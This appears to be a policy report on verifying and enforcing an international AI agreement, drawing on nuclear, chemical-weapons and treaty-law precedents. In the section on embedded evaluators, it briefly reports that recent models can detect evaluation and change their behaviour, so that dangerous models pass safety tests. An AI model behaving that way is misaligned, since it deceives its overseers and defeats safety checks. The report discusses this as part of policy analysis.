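The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones, which the 1963 treaty left out. It has never taken effect, because 44 specific states must ratify it first, and the United States and China are among those that haven't. But the CTBTO already runs most of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories. The stations record tremors, underwater sounds and pressure waves in the air, and collect radioactive particles and gases.

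Analysts in Vienna combine the readings, estimate when and where each event happened and how strong it was, and send the results to member states along with the raw data. They don't rule on whether an event was a nuclear test, because the treaty leaves that judgement to the states. If the treaty took effect, a state that suspected a test could also request a site inspection, which would need 30 votes from a 51-member executive council.

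Open data can correct a mistaken accusation. On 16 August 1997 seismic stations recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has a nuclear test site. American officials suspected a test and asked Moscow to explain. Seismologists outside the government used readings from stations in several countries to place the tremor under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. By November the CIA had accepted that the tremor wasn't nuclear, without any international official having to contradict the United States.

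An AI network of this kind would be harder to build. Instruments in Norway can detect a tremor in Russia without Russia's consent, but an electricity meter for B's building has to be in B. Apart from satellite pictures, most of the useful data would come from sensors that B had allowed, and B would not put one in a building it was hiding. The network would be more useful at declared sites. International organisations already rely heavily on such equipment. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, their inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties did.

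### Inspectors report, governments vote

The IAEA's written procedure for handling non-compliance is almost automatic. Under Article XII.C of its 1957 statute, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board, made up of 35 governments, finds that a country has not complied, it must report the non-compliance to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

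Findlay explains in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (2016) that, in practice, the IAEA has a choice at nearly every step. Its members have never agreed on what non-compliance means. Its Board may ask for another report instead of deciding, and it may delay telling the Security Council. When the Board reported Romania and Libya "for information purposes only", the Council understood that it wasn't expected to act and did nothing.

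The inspectors' choice of words has political consequences. In 2003, after an Iranian opposition group had exposed secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak, the United States wanted IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei to report "non-compliance", hoping that the word would force the case to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and didn't want that yet. The agency's lawyers advised ElBaradei that he could choose his words, and he reported "breaches" instead. According to Findlay, the agency's staff had still not used "non-compliance" about Iran, or in any newer case, by 2016.

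The Board has voted four times on the main questions about Iran:

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Iran has not complied | 22 | 1 (Venezuela) | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 (Cuba, Syria, Venezuela) | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Iran has not complied | 19 | 3 (Burkina Faso, China, Russia) | 11 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 (China, Niger, Russia) | 8 |

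The Board usually decides by consensus, so holding a vote in 2005 was itself a sign of trouble. Russia and China abstained, and India unexpectedly voted in favour. Observers attributed India's vote to its new relationship with Washington, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran feels the heat*. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) blamed the result on pressure from "certain powers". But in February 2006 Russia and China voted to report Iran to the Security Council, which later imposed sanctions.

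The second finding came in June 2025. Since 2019 the agency had been asking Iran to explain man-made uranium particles at places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. The IAEA resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) found that Iran had failed to cooperate fully and quickly with this investigation, and that this failure was non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons.

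So the Board found that Iran had not answered questions it had a duty to answer, not that it was building a bomb. Similarly, if B had promised in an AI agreement to explain large unlisted buildings and let inspectors in, a council could find B in breach for refusing, even if nobody could establish what the chips had been doing. But a state may refuse for reasons other than hiding a violation, as Saddam Hussein did, so the council should find only that B failed to cooperate.

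### Iran's objections

Before the vote, Iran answered the charges in a note that the agency circulated, the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It argued that the case rested on forged documents from Israel, a country that had sabotaged Iranian sites and assassinated Iranian scientists. It also said that the Board had closed the matter in 2015 and that saboteurs had probably planted the uranium.

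The objection about 2015 is weak. Findlay writes that the Board closed its consideration of Iran's alleged past weapons work that December but did not declare every issue resolved, and that the agency's questions about the particles date from 2019. The Board did not find Iran's explanations about sabotage technically credible. No one can tell from uranium particles who left them, so an outsider has to judge Iran's explanations by other evidence, such as the director general's conclusion that Iran had moved equipment or nuclear material out of a warehouse at Turquzabad in 2018.

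Iran's objection to the use of Israeli intelligence was stronger. The agency collected and tested its own samples, so its findings about the particles did not depend on Israel's word. But an inspectorate that follows only one government's tips will look for breaches only among that government's enemies. Ignoring such tips would be foolish, and the best protection is to treat them as leads to confirm independently and to seek information from governments on all sides.

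Iran responded to the June 2025 finding by announcing another enrichment plant, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). The next day Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States later joined in. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2026). Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. It has since let inspectors visit some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones.

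Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said in November 2026 that blaming his country for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster (PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). That is a reasonable answer about inspections during a war, but it is less convincing about written reports. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that Iran has also refused to send updated reports on its nuclear material, which it could do without letting anyone in. Iran might reply that its enemies could use such a report to choose where to bomb.

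The Board took 454 days to move from its second finding to a report to the Security Council. Russia and China joined Iran in saying that the decision had no legal basis, and either can veto any new measure. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). (UN sanctions had already returned in 2025 by another route.)

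Iran could not veto the Board's own verdict, which needs only a majority of the votes cast. An AI council that copied the Board could still favour the leading AI powers. On the Board, 13 of the 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the wider membership elects the other 22 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). If AI powers had reserved seats, B would vote on its own case. Its trading partners would vote too, and they could most easily avoid offending either side by abstaining.

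### Naming the attackers in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and let the OPCW supervise the destruction of the weapons it declared. Reports of chlorine attacks soon followed. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission, which could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons but had no authority to identify the attacker.

In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed more than 80 people. It blamed Islamic State, one of the government's enemies, for two attacks with mustard gas.

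The Mechanism's mandate lasted only a year at a time. On 24 October 2017, Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed renewing the mandate, two days before the Mechanism issued its findings on Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed two more attempts to renew it on 16 and 17 November, and the Mechanism closed.

Russia objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and that the samples came from a rebel-held area. Those are real weaknesses. The investigators replied that the town had been too dangerous to visit, and they had chemical evidence that didn't depend on witnesses. The sarin contained impurities that matched an ingredient from Syria's stockpile, which the OPCW had sampled before destroying it, so anyone who wanted to frame the government would have needed that ingredient.

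Supporters of the Mechanism then turned to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. Britain and 11 other countries asked for a special session of all members in May 2018, and more than 64 countries approved the request, according to *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018). On 27 June the members voted by 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast and received 77%. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, records that 26 countries abstained and that the members rejected all five proposed amendments.

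Russia declared its "categorical disagreement" (Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*). It argued that the OPCW was exceeding its powers and had no right to assess the work of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the OPCW had neither set up nor controlled (Russian Embassy in Nepal's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018)). Supporters could reply that the Convention bans the use of chemical weapons and lets its members consider any matter within its scope. But the Convention does not mention a team that assigns blame, and no court has ruled on the question. Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid this dispute by creating such a team at the start.

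The new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020. The team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in Ltamenah in March 2017. That standard of proof is lower than the one a criminal court would use. In later reports, the team blamed the government for chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma in 2018 and Islamic State for a mustard attack in 2015.

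Governments, not the team, decided what should happen to Syria. The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 governments, considered the first report. According to HSToday, the Council concluded that Syria must have failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons. It gave Syria 90 days to declare the rest, but Syria did not do so. In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote in the organisation, stand for election to the Council and hold any office. Syria remained bound by the Convention and still had to admit inspectors.

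Syria denied every attack, called the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team illegitimate and refused to let it into the country. The most awkward objections came from two former OPCW inspectors, who disputed the fact-finding mission's report on Douma, where 43 people died. One had concluded that someone might have placed the two gas cylinders by hand rather than dropping them from a helicopter. The OPCW's director general stood by the report and said the two men had incomplete information. In 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team examined the theory that someone had staged the attack and rejected it after consulting outside experts. Investigating the theory was a better reply than questioning the inspectors' standing, but an organisation that publishes dissenting analysis from the beginning would have less trouble with leaks.

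After the Assad government fell in December 2024, Syria's new leaders let the OPCW visit sites that Assad had never declared. The existence of these sites supports the Council's conclusion that the original declaration was incomplete, though it doesn't prove who carried out each attack.

If A and B had a similar team, it could try to establish whether B's government, a company or a runaway AI agent had started the suspected run. It would still face the main difficulty that investigators faced in Syria. The team investigating Syria could work without the government's permission because fragments, samples and witnesses had left the country, whereas a training run leaves most of its traces inside the building.

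### The inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection seems ideal for this situation. Any party can request one at any place in another party's territory, declared or not, and the accused state can't refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of 41 governments, vote to do so within 12 hours, so abstentions help the accuser.

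There is no public record of anyone using this right since the Convention took effect in 1997. Yet the United States has repeatedly declared Russia and Iran in breach of the Convention in its annual compliance reports.

States have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. An accuser has to name the place and justify its suspicion, which may expose a source. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect will claim innocence, even if it has only moved the evidence. The accused state may demand an inspection in return, and the Council can ask an accuser that has abused the right to request inspections to pay the costs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states don't request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron.

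Governments also have less confrontational options. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, Britain invited the OPCW to test samples in England rather than asking for an inspection in Russia. The first request for an inspection will seem more hostile the longer states go without making one. The right to request an inspection may still have deterred some states from building secret factories, but nobody can measure that effect.

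The timetable also gives a host time to prepare. Inspectors can arrive 12 hours after the host receives notice, but the host may take another 108 hours to let them inside the site. In those five days, B could erase its records and remove the finished model. Removing 7,000 chips and their cooling equipment without being detected by satellite would be much harder. A challenge inspection would therefore be more useful for enforcing a rule about undeclared clusters than a rule about training runs.

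An AI agreement could make such visits less dramatic by giving each side a few every year and expecting it to use them all. New START inspectors visited Russian bases under a yearly quota, and no visit implied an accusation. If A had three visits to undeclared places each year, it could use two on harmless warehouses and the third on B's suspicious building.

### Spying through inspectors

After the Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998. It had no satellites and few permanent staff, so governments lent it experts and gave it intelligence, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane for it. For example, governments told UNSCOM that Iraq had imported tonnes of the material used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. The inspectors kept asking where it had gone, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological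 warfare agents. It still denied having put them into weapons, and admitted doing so only in August, after a senior official had defected.

But the governments that helped UNSCOM also used it for their own purposes. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The antennas had intercepted Iraqi military communications for years without UNSCOM's knowledge. UNSCOM had also approved some eavesdropping of its own to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons, and it depended on foreign intelligence services to process the recordings.

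Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and this turned out to be partly true. But Iraq was also hiding things from them, so the spying doesn't explain all its obstruction. In December 1998 the inspectors left just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and UNSCOM never returned. The Security Council replaced it a year later with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from governments but refused to give them intelligence in return.

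States accused of breaches still claim that inspectors are spies. In July 2025 an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament accused IAEA inspectors of spying on nuclear sites and claimed that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists (Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025)). Shafaq News reports no evidence for either claim. After Iraq, though, an inspectorate can't expect governments to dismiss such claims automatically.

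Outsiders can also steal information from honest inspectors. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian intelligence officers in The Hague. Their car, parked next to the OPCW's headquarters, contained equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Russia said the men were on a routine trip. An organisation that kept detailed plans of every large AI data centre would be an even more attractive target. It should therefore store as little as possible and leave sensitive records with the host, who could seal them so that inspectors would notice any later change.

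### Finding and paying the inspectors

IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred AI inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, more than the OPCW's total annual spending.

The inspectorate could borrow engineers whose governments or companies kept paying them, but borrowed staff may spy for their real employers, as happened at UNSCOM. It could also hire people at the end of their careers, or ask governments to pay AI inspectors far more than other international officials. The cheapest solution is to write rules that ordinary technicians can verify by counting chips, reading serial numbers and checking seals. A smaller group of highly paid specialists could deal with disputed training records.

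Another difficulty is that the OPCW lets most of its staff stay for no more than seven years. The limit spreads the jobs among member countries and discourages officials from building careers on pleasing powerful governments, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that it makes the organisation lose expertise. They expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so some turnover at an AI inspectorate would bring in people with current skills. But losing the few who remember how a particular country hid things would still weaken inspections.

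Member governments also control the budget. A large contributor that dislikes a finding can pay late, and a small country that can't pay may lose its vote. One of the 35 governments on the IAEA's Board could not vote on Iran in September 2026 because it was behind on its dues, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). A and B could protect their inspectors by paying several years of costs in advance into a fund that neither could withdraw from alone.

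### A judge with no police

Even a well-funded inspectorate can't force B to do anything. Economists have studied how a judge who can't enforce rulings can still be useful. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast model the merchant courts of medieval Europe, with the fairs of Champagne in mind. Merchants came to these fairs from distant cities and might never meet the same partner twice, so a cheated merchant couldn't punish the cheat by refusing to trade with him again. Other merchants could refuse, but only if they knew what he had done.

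In the model, a merchant can pay the judge before a deal to find out whether his partner has ignored an earlier ruling. If the partner then cheats him, he can pay to bring a complaint, and the judge may order the partner to pay damages. The judge can't collect the money and only keeps a record of who refused to pay. Merchants who consult the record won't trade honestly with anyone on it.

Merchants might be tempted to let others pay for these enquiries, so in the model only those who made an enquiry can bring a complaint. If a merchant skips the fee, his partner knows that the merchant has no protection.

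Suppose an honest deal is worth 1 to each merchant, and cheating an honest partner is worth α. An enquiry costs Q, a complaint costs C and the damages are J. Each merchant values a gain in the next round of trade at δ times the same gain now. In a simplified version of the model, where paying damages costs the payer exactly what the victim receives, the system works if:

J ≥ α − 1

J ≥ C

J ≤ (1 − Q) × δ / (1 − δ)

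The damages must at least equal the extra profit from cheating, or cheating would be profitable. They must also cover the cost of complaining, or victims wouldn't complain. But they can't exceed the value of the cheat's future trade, or he would rather go on the list than pay. If α is 3, C is 0.5, Q is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, any damages between 2 and 8.1 will work. If the merchants care less about the future and δ is 0.5, their future trade is worth 0.9, and no damages will work.

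The model may not describe the Champagne fairs very well. The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that public authorities ran the courts there and could seize goods and imprison debtors. Their argument weakens the historical example but not the logic that a trusted record lets people who weren't involved in a dispute punish whoever ignored the ruling.

Among many states, an outside verdict on AI could do the same. Suppose B would gain 5 by cheating. A's cooperation is worth 2 to B, and eight other countries' cooperation is worth 0.5 each. If they all withdraw, B loses 6, more than it gains by cheating. If half of the eight don't trust the verdict and keep cooperating, B loses only 4 and still gains overall. A's own accusation might not persuade enough of them, but a respected inspectorate's finding could. If some of the eight make chips or chipmaking machines, their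 cooperation would be worth much more.

The model fails if A and B are the only parties that matter. The judge's record is valuable because it informs strangers, and a two-party agreement has none. A already knows whether B has ignored a ruling in A's favour. An outsider could still help the two governments establish the facts, but publishing the findings would add little pressure to comply.

A also can't replace B. A merchant who avoids a cheat can trade with someone else at the fair, but if A stops cooperating with B, A loses the agreement's protection. A secret AI model could also be worth far more than one dishonest sale. If B expected it to bring lasting military superiority, α would be enormous and B would place little value on future cooperation with A, so the first and third conditions would be hard to meet. The judge in the model also never makes a mistake about who cheated, whereas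 any real inspectorate could.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies that develop the most advanced AI. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this and that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. The Chinese technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that an evaluator would have the same access as an employee during a model's training and could test whether the model had crossed an agreed danger threshold.

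That is far more access than any arms inspector has had. The Americans at Votkinsk stood outside the factory gate and couldn't watch production. An embedded evaluator could see how much computation a run used, which safety tests the developers carried out, and whether they stopped when a test went badly.

Tests of what a model can do are much less reliable than checks on the size of its training run. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this. An honest evaluator could therefore certify a dangerous model as safe.

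An evaluator also sees only one company. Someone working inside Anthropic could not confirm that the American government had no secret AI project, or that another company had reported all its clusters. Even within the company, the evaluator might know only about the computers its managers had disclosed.

Who receives the evaluator's report matters just as much. The pledges are promises by American companies and give China no right to see the results. For a report to count as evidence under an agreement, the evaluator would need a duty to send it to the other government, and the company would need to accept that it couldn't edit the report first.

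Beijing would have good reasons to doubt an American evaluator. The company might have chosen and paid the evaluator, who might hope to work there later. American law could forbid the evaluator to disclose classified work. Amodei's essay also called for blocking chip sales to China, and Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the proposal's competitive effects as well as its safety benefits. Washington would have similar doubts about evaluators in Chinese companies. China's current rules let regulators examine training data and algorithms, but they don't give an independent outsider a continuing role inside a developer.

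Each government could send its own evaluators to the other's companies, but they could use their employee-level access to spy. Evaluators from a third country might be more acceptable to both. They would need legal immunity for their reports, a salary that didn't come from the company, and a partner of another nationality who had to sign every statement. It may be impossible to find such people. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests building monitoring into the hardware when the parties can't agree on an auditor. Expert estimates of how long this would take range from two years to never.

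The Board also suggests a data centre that rivals build and guard together. Evaluators could run agreed tests there on a model that neither side could copy, and the other government would receive only the results. This would ease some of the fears about spying, but B could submit a weaker version of its model and keep the real one back.

In the invented case, evaluators at B's declared companies would have no access to the unlisted building, but they might still notice signs of its use. If a company released a model that had plainly needed 10^25 operations, and the evaluators' records accounted for only 2 × 10^24, someone must have done the rest of the training elsewhere. Such estimates are rough, because better methods can reduce the computation a model needs, but a fivefold gap would justify asking the company for the missing training records.

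## Responding to a breach

Suppose A's own analysts or an outside body find that B carried out a secret training run. A must then choose a response. The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked in a January 1961 article what should follow the detection of a breach. He argued that even a very good inspection system won't deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the other side's reaction.

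*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) lists what a country caught cheating might face. World opinion might turn against it, and the injured country might react politically. The injured country might also take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or go further. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) reports that Iklé expected little from world opinion because the public soon forgets. He also thought the injured country might avoid sanctions to protect policies it cared about more.

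A response that only restores the situation before the agreement is a weak deterrent. If B trains a secret model and A responds by training one too, B is about as well off as if the two had never signed, and if A hadn't noticed, B would have been ahead. The earlier formula for inspections implies that even near-certain detection won't deter B if B loses nothing by being caught.

Iklé therefore wanted a response that would leave the violator worse off than if there had been no agreement, such as a lasting rise in the injured country's military spending. The injured country would have to pay for the weapons and risk a faster arms race, which he called a "double sacrifice". The threat works only if a potential violator believes its rival would make both sacrifices.

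Other countries may not help. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's. A secret AI model might worry more countries than a distant bomb would, since its owner could use it against computers anywhere. But a country that trades heavily with B and has no quarrel with it might prefer to stay out.

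### What the law allows

A has several legal options, and some of them don't require a breach at all.

| Response | Must B be in breach? | Main conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful act | No | A breaks no promise to B | A cancels a summit |
| Countermeasure | Yes | Proportionate, temporary and without force | A withholds data it owes B |
| Suspension or termination | Yes, and the breach must be serious | Written notice, usually three months | A stops applying the agreement |
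| Withdrawal | Usually not | Whatever notice the agreement requires | A leaves for good |

If A is unsure of its verdict, the safest response is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. Unless A has promised to sell B advanced chips, it can stop selling them without proving anything. But a rival may already have used most of these options. The United States restricted chip sales to China long before the two countries discussed an AI agreement, so it has less left to withhold.

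The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the rules for suspending and ending treaties. Under Article 60, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a "material breach", the other may suspend all or part of the treaty, or end it. A material breach means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. B's secret run would qualify because the agreement exists to make such runs visible, but a register update that arrived two days late would not.

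When one party to a multilateral treaty commits a material breach, the others can suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party can also suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position. An AI treaty that capped training runs would probably meet that last condition, because the other parties would be limiting their training while a rival exceeded the cap.

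The procedure in Article 65 is slow. A must tell B in writing what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If B objects, the two must look for a peaceful solution. After 12 months without a solution, either can ask for a conciliation commission. Choosing its five members can take another four months, and the commission then has a year to write a non-binding report. If B objected on the last day of the first three months, A might wait 31 months for the report. B's suspected run would take only six weeks, so A would surely claim special urgency, which B would surely dispute.

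A also shouldn't wait too long to respond. Under Article 45, a state loses the right to invoke a breach if it learns the facts and then acts as though it accepts that the treaty remains in force. If A wants to spend months on private talks, it should say in writing that it reserves its rights.

The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. China has ratified it but opted out of the article on conciliation and courts. An AI agreement between them would therefore need its own timetable for responding to a breach.

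Withdrawal usually depends on the agreement's own terms. If the agreement has no withdrawal clause, the Convention allows a party to leave only if the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the party must give at least 12 months' notice. A party that leaves is still responsible for its earlier breaches. But a short notice period would help a party that wanted to cheat. If the period were 30 days, B could prepare its chips and data while still a member, then lawfully start the run on the day it left.

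### Countermeasures

Countermeasures suit a state that wants to save the agreement. The International Law Commission (2001) set out the rules for them in its articles on state responsibility. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001 and commended them to governments (Tams, 2002). The articles are not a treaty, but courts have since relied on many of them as a statement of customary law.

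Under Articles 49 and 53, a state may take countermeasures only to make the other state stop its breach and repair the damage, and must end them once that state has done so. The measures should also be reversible as far as possible. A state may not use them to punish, which rules out much of what Iklé wanted, at least where it involves breaking a promise to the violator. A state can raise its military spending without breaking any such promise.

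Some responses to a breach of an AI agreement are hard to reverse. If A answers B's secret training run with an undeclared run of its own, it can later delete the model, but its engineers will remember what they learned. The Commission similarly points out that a duty to give notice of an activity is worthless once the activity has taken place. A could instead withhold its data-centre records from B, keep them sealed, and hand them over when B complies.

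Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be proportionate to the injury, taking into account how serious the breach was. A state can be right about the breach and still fail this test. Hungary abandoned a dam project on the Danube that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting much of the river. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that Hungary had broken the agreement, but that the diversion was unlawful because it was disproportionate.

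Article 50 forbids countermeasures that involve force or violate fundamental human rights. A must also respect B's diplomats and follow any procedure the two have agreed for settling the dispute. If the agreement has an international inspectorate, A can't expel its officials to punish B, because A owes the organisation a duty to protect them.

Under Article 52, A must call on B to comply, announce the countermeasures and offer to negotiate before acting. A may first take urgent steps that delay would defeat, such as freezing money that B could move within hours. A must stop its countermeasures if the breach has ended and a court with power to bind both sides is hearing the case, but A and B have no such court.

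The law is less clear on what A's allies may do. Article 54 lets some states that were not injured by a breach take "lawful measures" against the violator, but it doesn't settle whether these include countermeasures, because the Commission thought there was too little state practice to decide. Allies outside the agreement would be safer taking unfriendly steps that breach none of their own obligations.

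### The airline dispute of 1978

The best-known statement of the rule that each state judges for itself comes from a dispute between France and the United States over air travel. As IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016) explains, the two countries had agreed that American airlines could fly from the US west coast to Paris via London. In 1978 Pan Am planned to move its Paris passengers to a smaller plane in London, and France objected that the agreement did not allow this.

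Pan Am went ahead, and in early May French police prevented its passengers from getting off in Paris. In response, the American aviation regulator ordered Air France to stop flying to Los Angeles. Before the order took effect, the two governments agreed to put the dispute to three arbitrators.

In its award of 9 December 1978, published by the United Nations, the tribunal held that "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States", unless a treaty provides otherwise. A state that believes another has broken an obligation to it may take countermeasures, within the limits on the use of force. The arbitrators found unanimously that the American response was lawful. They also found, by two votes to one, that Pan Am could change planes in London if the journey remained one continuous service.

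The award required only rough proportionality. Stopping Air France's flights would probably have cost the French more than Pan Am had lost, but the arbitrators also considered the principle at stake, because the United States had similar agreements with many countries. They admitted their assessment was very approximate. Paul Reuter, the arbitrator who disagreed about the planes, doubted that the response was proportionate, though he voted for it.

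The arbitrators allowed countermeasures but warned that they could lead to escalation. They urged states to use them with "great moderation" and to count on the other side's good sense rather than its weakness. They also held that a state loses the right to start countermeasures once a tribunal can order temporary protection that serves the same purpose. Until then, the state must do all it can to speed up the case.

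The International Law Commission rejected the view that an honest belief in a breach is enough to justify countermeasures, although the award could suggest that it is. A state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril", because if there was no breach, its response is itself unlawful. So if A withholds records over a training run that never happened, A has broken the agreement, even if it honestly believed the run took place, and B may take countermeasures of its own.

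This rule should discourage careless accusations, but someone has to apply it, as the arbitrators did for France and the United States. Without a tribunal, A may never face a ruling that it was wrong, and B's opinion on the matter counts for no more than A's.

### New START

The United States and Russia took this path with New START. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them restart. It complained that Western sanctions and travel restrictions stopped its inspectors from reaching American bases, which the United States denied.

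In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying with New START. It was the first time the United States had formally accused Russia of violating the treaty since it took effect in 2011. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia had refused to reschedule inspections and that the treaty's joint commission had not met since October 2021.

Russia didn't return to compliance. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, mainly because of Western support for Ukraine. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty itself. The treaty had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. Both governments said they would stay within the limits on warheads and launchers.

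The American countermeasures followed the Commission's rules closely. In March, Washington stopped sending Russia its twice-yearly weapons count. In June, it stopped most notifications about the location and status of its missiles, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and withheld telemetry from test flights. It told Moscow in advance and offered to reverse each step if Russia complied. It continued its missile launch warnings, which prevent one side from mistaking a test for an attack.

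The countermeasures did not persuade Russia to resume participation. Russia had already given up American data when it suspended participation, so withholding the data put little pressure on it. Its main grievance was the war in Ukraine, which no response within the treaty could resolve. Meanwhile, the United States could no longer carry out inspections. The State Department later judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, but could not confirm it.

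New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. In September 2025, President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but when the treaty expired he called for a new and better one instead of an extension. The following week, Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Neither Russian pledge came with inspections, and the two largest nuclear arsenals had no binding limits for the first time in decades.

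### Snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set the response to a breach in advance. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. The negotiators therefore agreed that after a complaint, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

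The deal provided for talks before any complaint reached the Council. A joint commission had 15 days to resolve the matter, and foreign ministers could take another 15. A three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion, and the commission then had five days to consider it. The process could take 35 days unless the parties extended it. If the complaining state was still unsatisfied and considered the breach significant, it could go to the Council.

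Britain, France and Germany used this right in 2025:

| Step in the Council | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A participant in the deal reports "significant non-performance" | The three governments did so on 28 August |
| If no member proposes keeping the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must | South Korea, as president, proposed it |
| The Council votes within 30 days of the complaint | On 19 September four members voted for the proposal, nine voted against and two abstained |
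| If no such proposal passes, the sanctions return after the thirtieth day | They returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September |

This resolution won only four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. The three governments had offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but they decided that Iran hadn't done enough. On 26 September Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also won only four votes.

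Russia and China argued that the complaint was void because the three European countries had skipped steps in the deal's procedure and had broken their promises by keeping sanctions that should have ended in October 2023. The European countries replied that they had started the procedure in January 2020 and that Iran had exceeded the limits on enrichment many times over. Nobody had the authority to settle the argument. The Council's resolution required only that a participant "believes" there has been significant non-performance, so the accuser decided whether there had been a breach.

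It was also unclear who counted as a participant. The United States left the deal in 2018. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors confirmed that Iran continued to comply at first, but Iran then reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, arguing that the Council's resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 members rejected or declined to support this claim, and the Council took no action.

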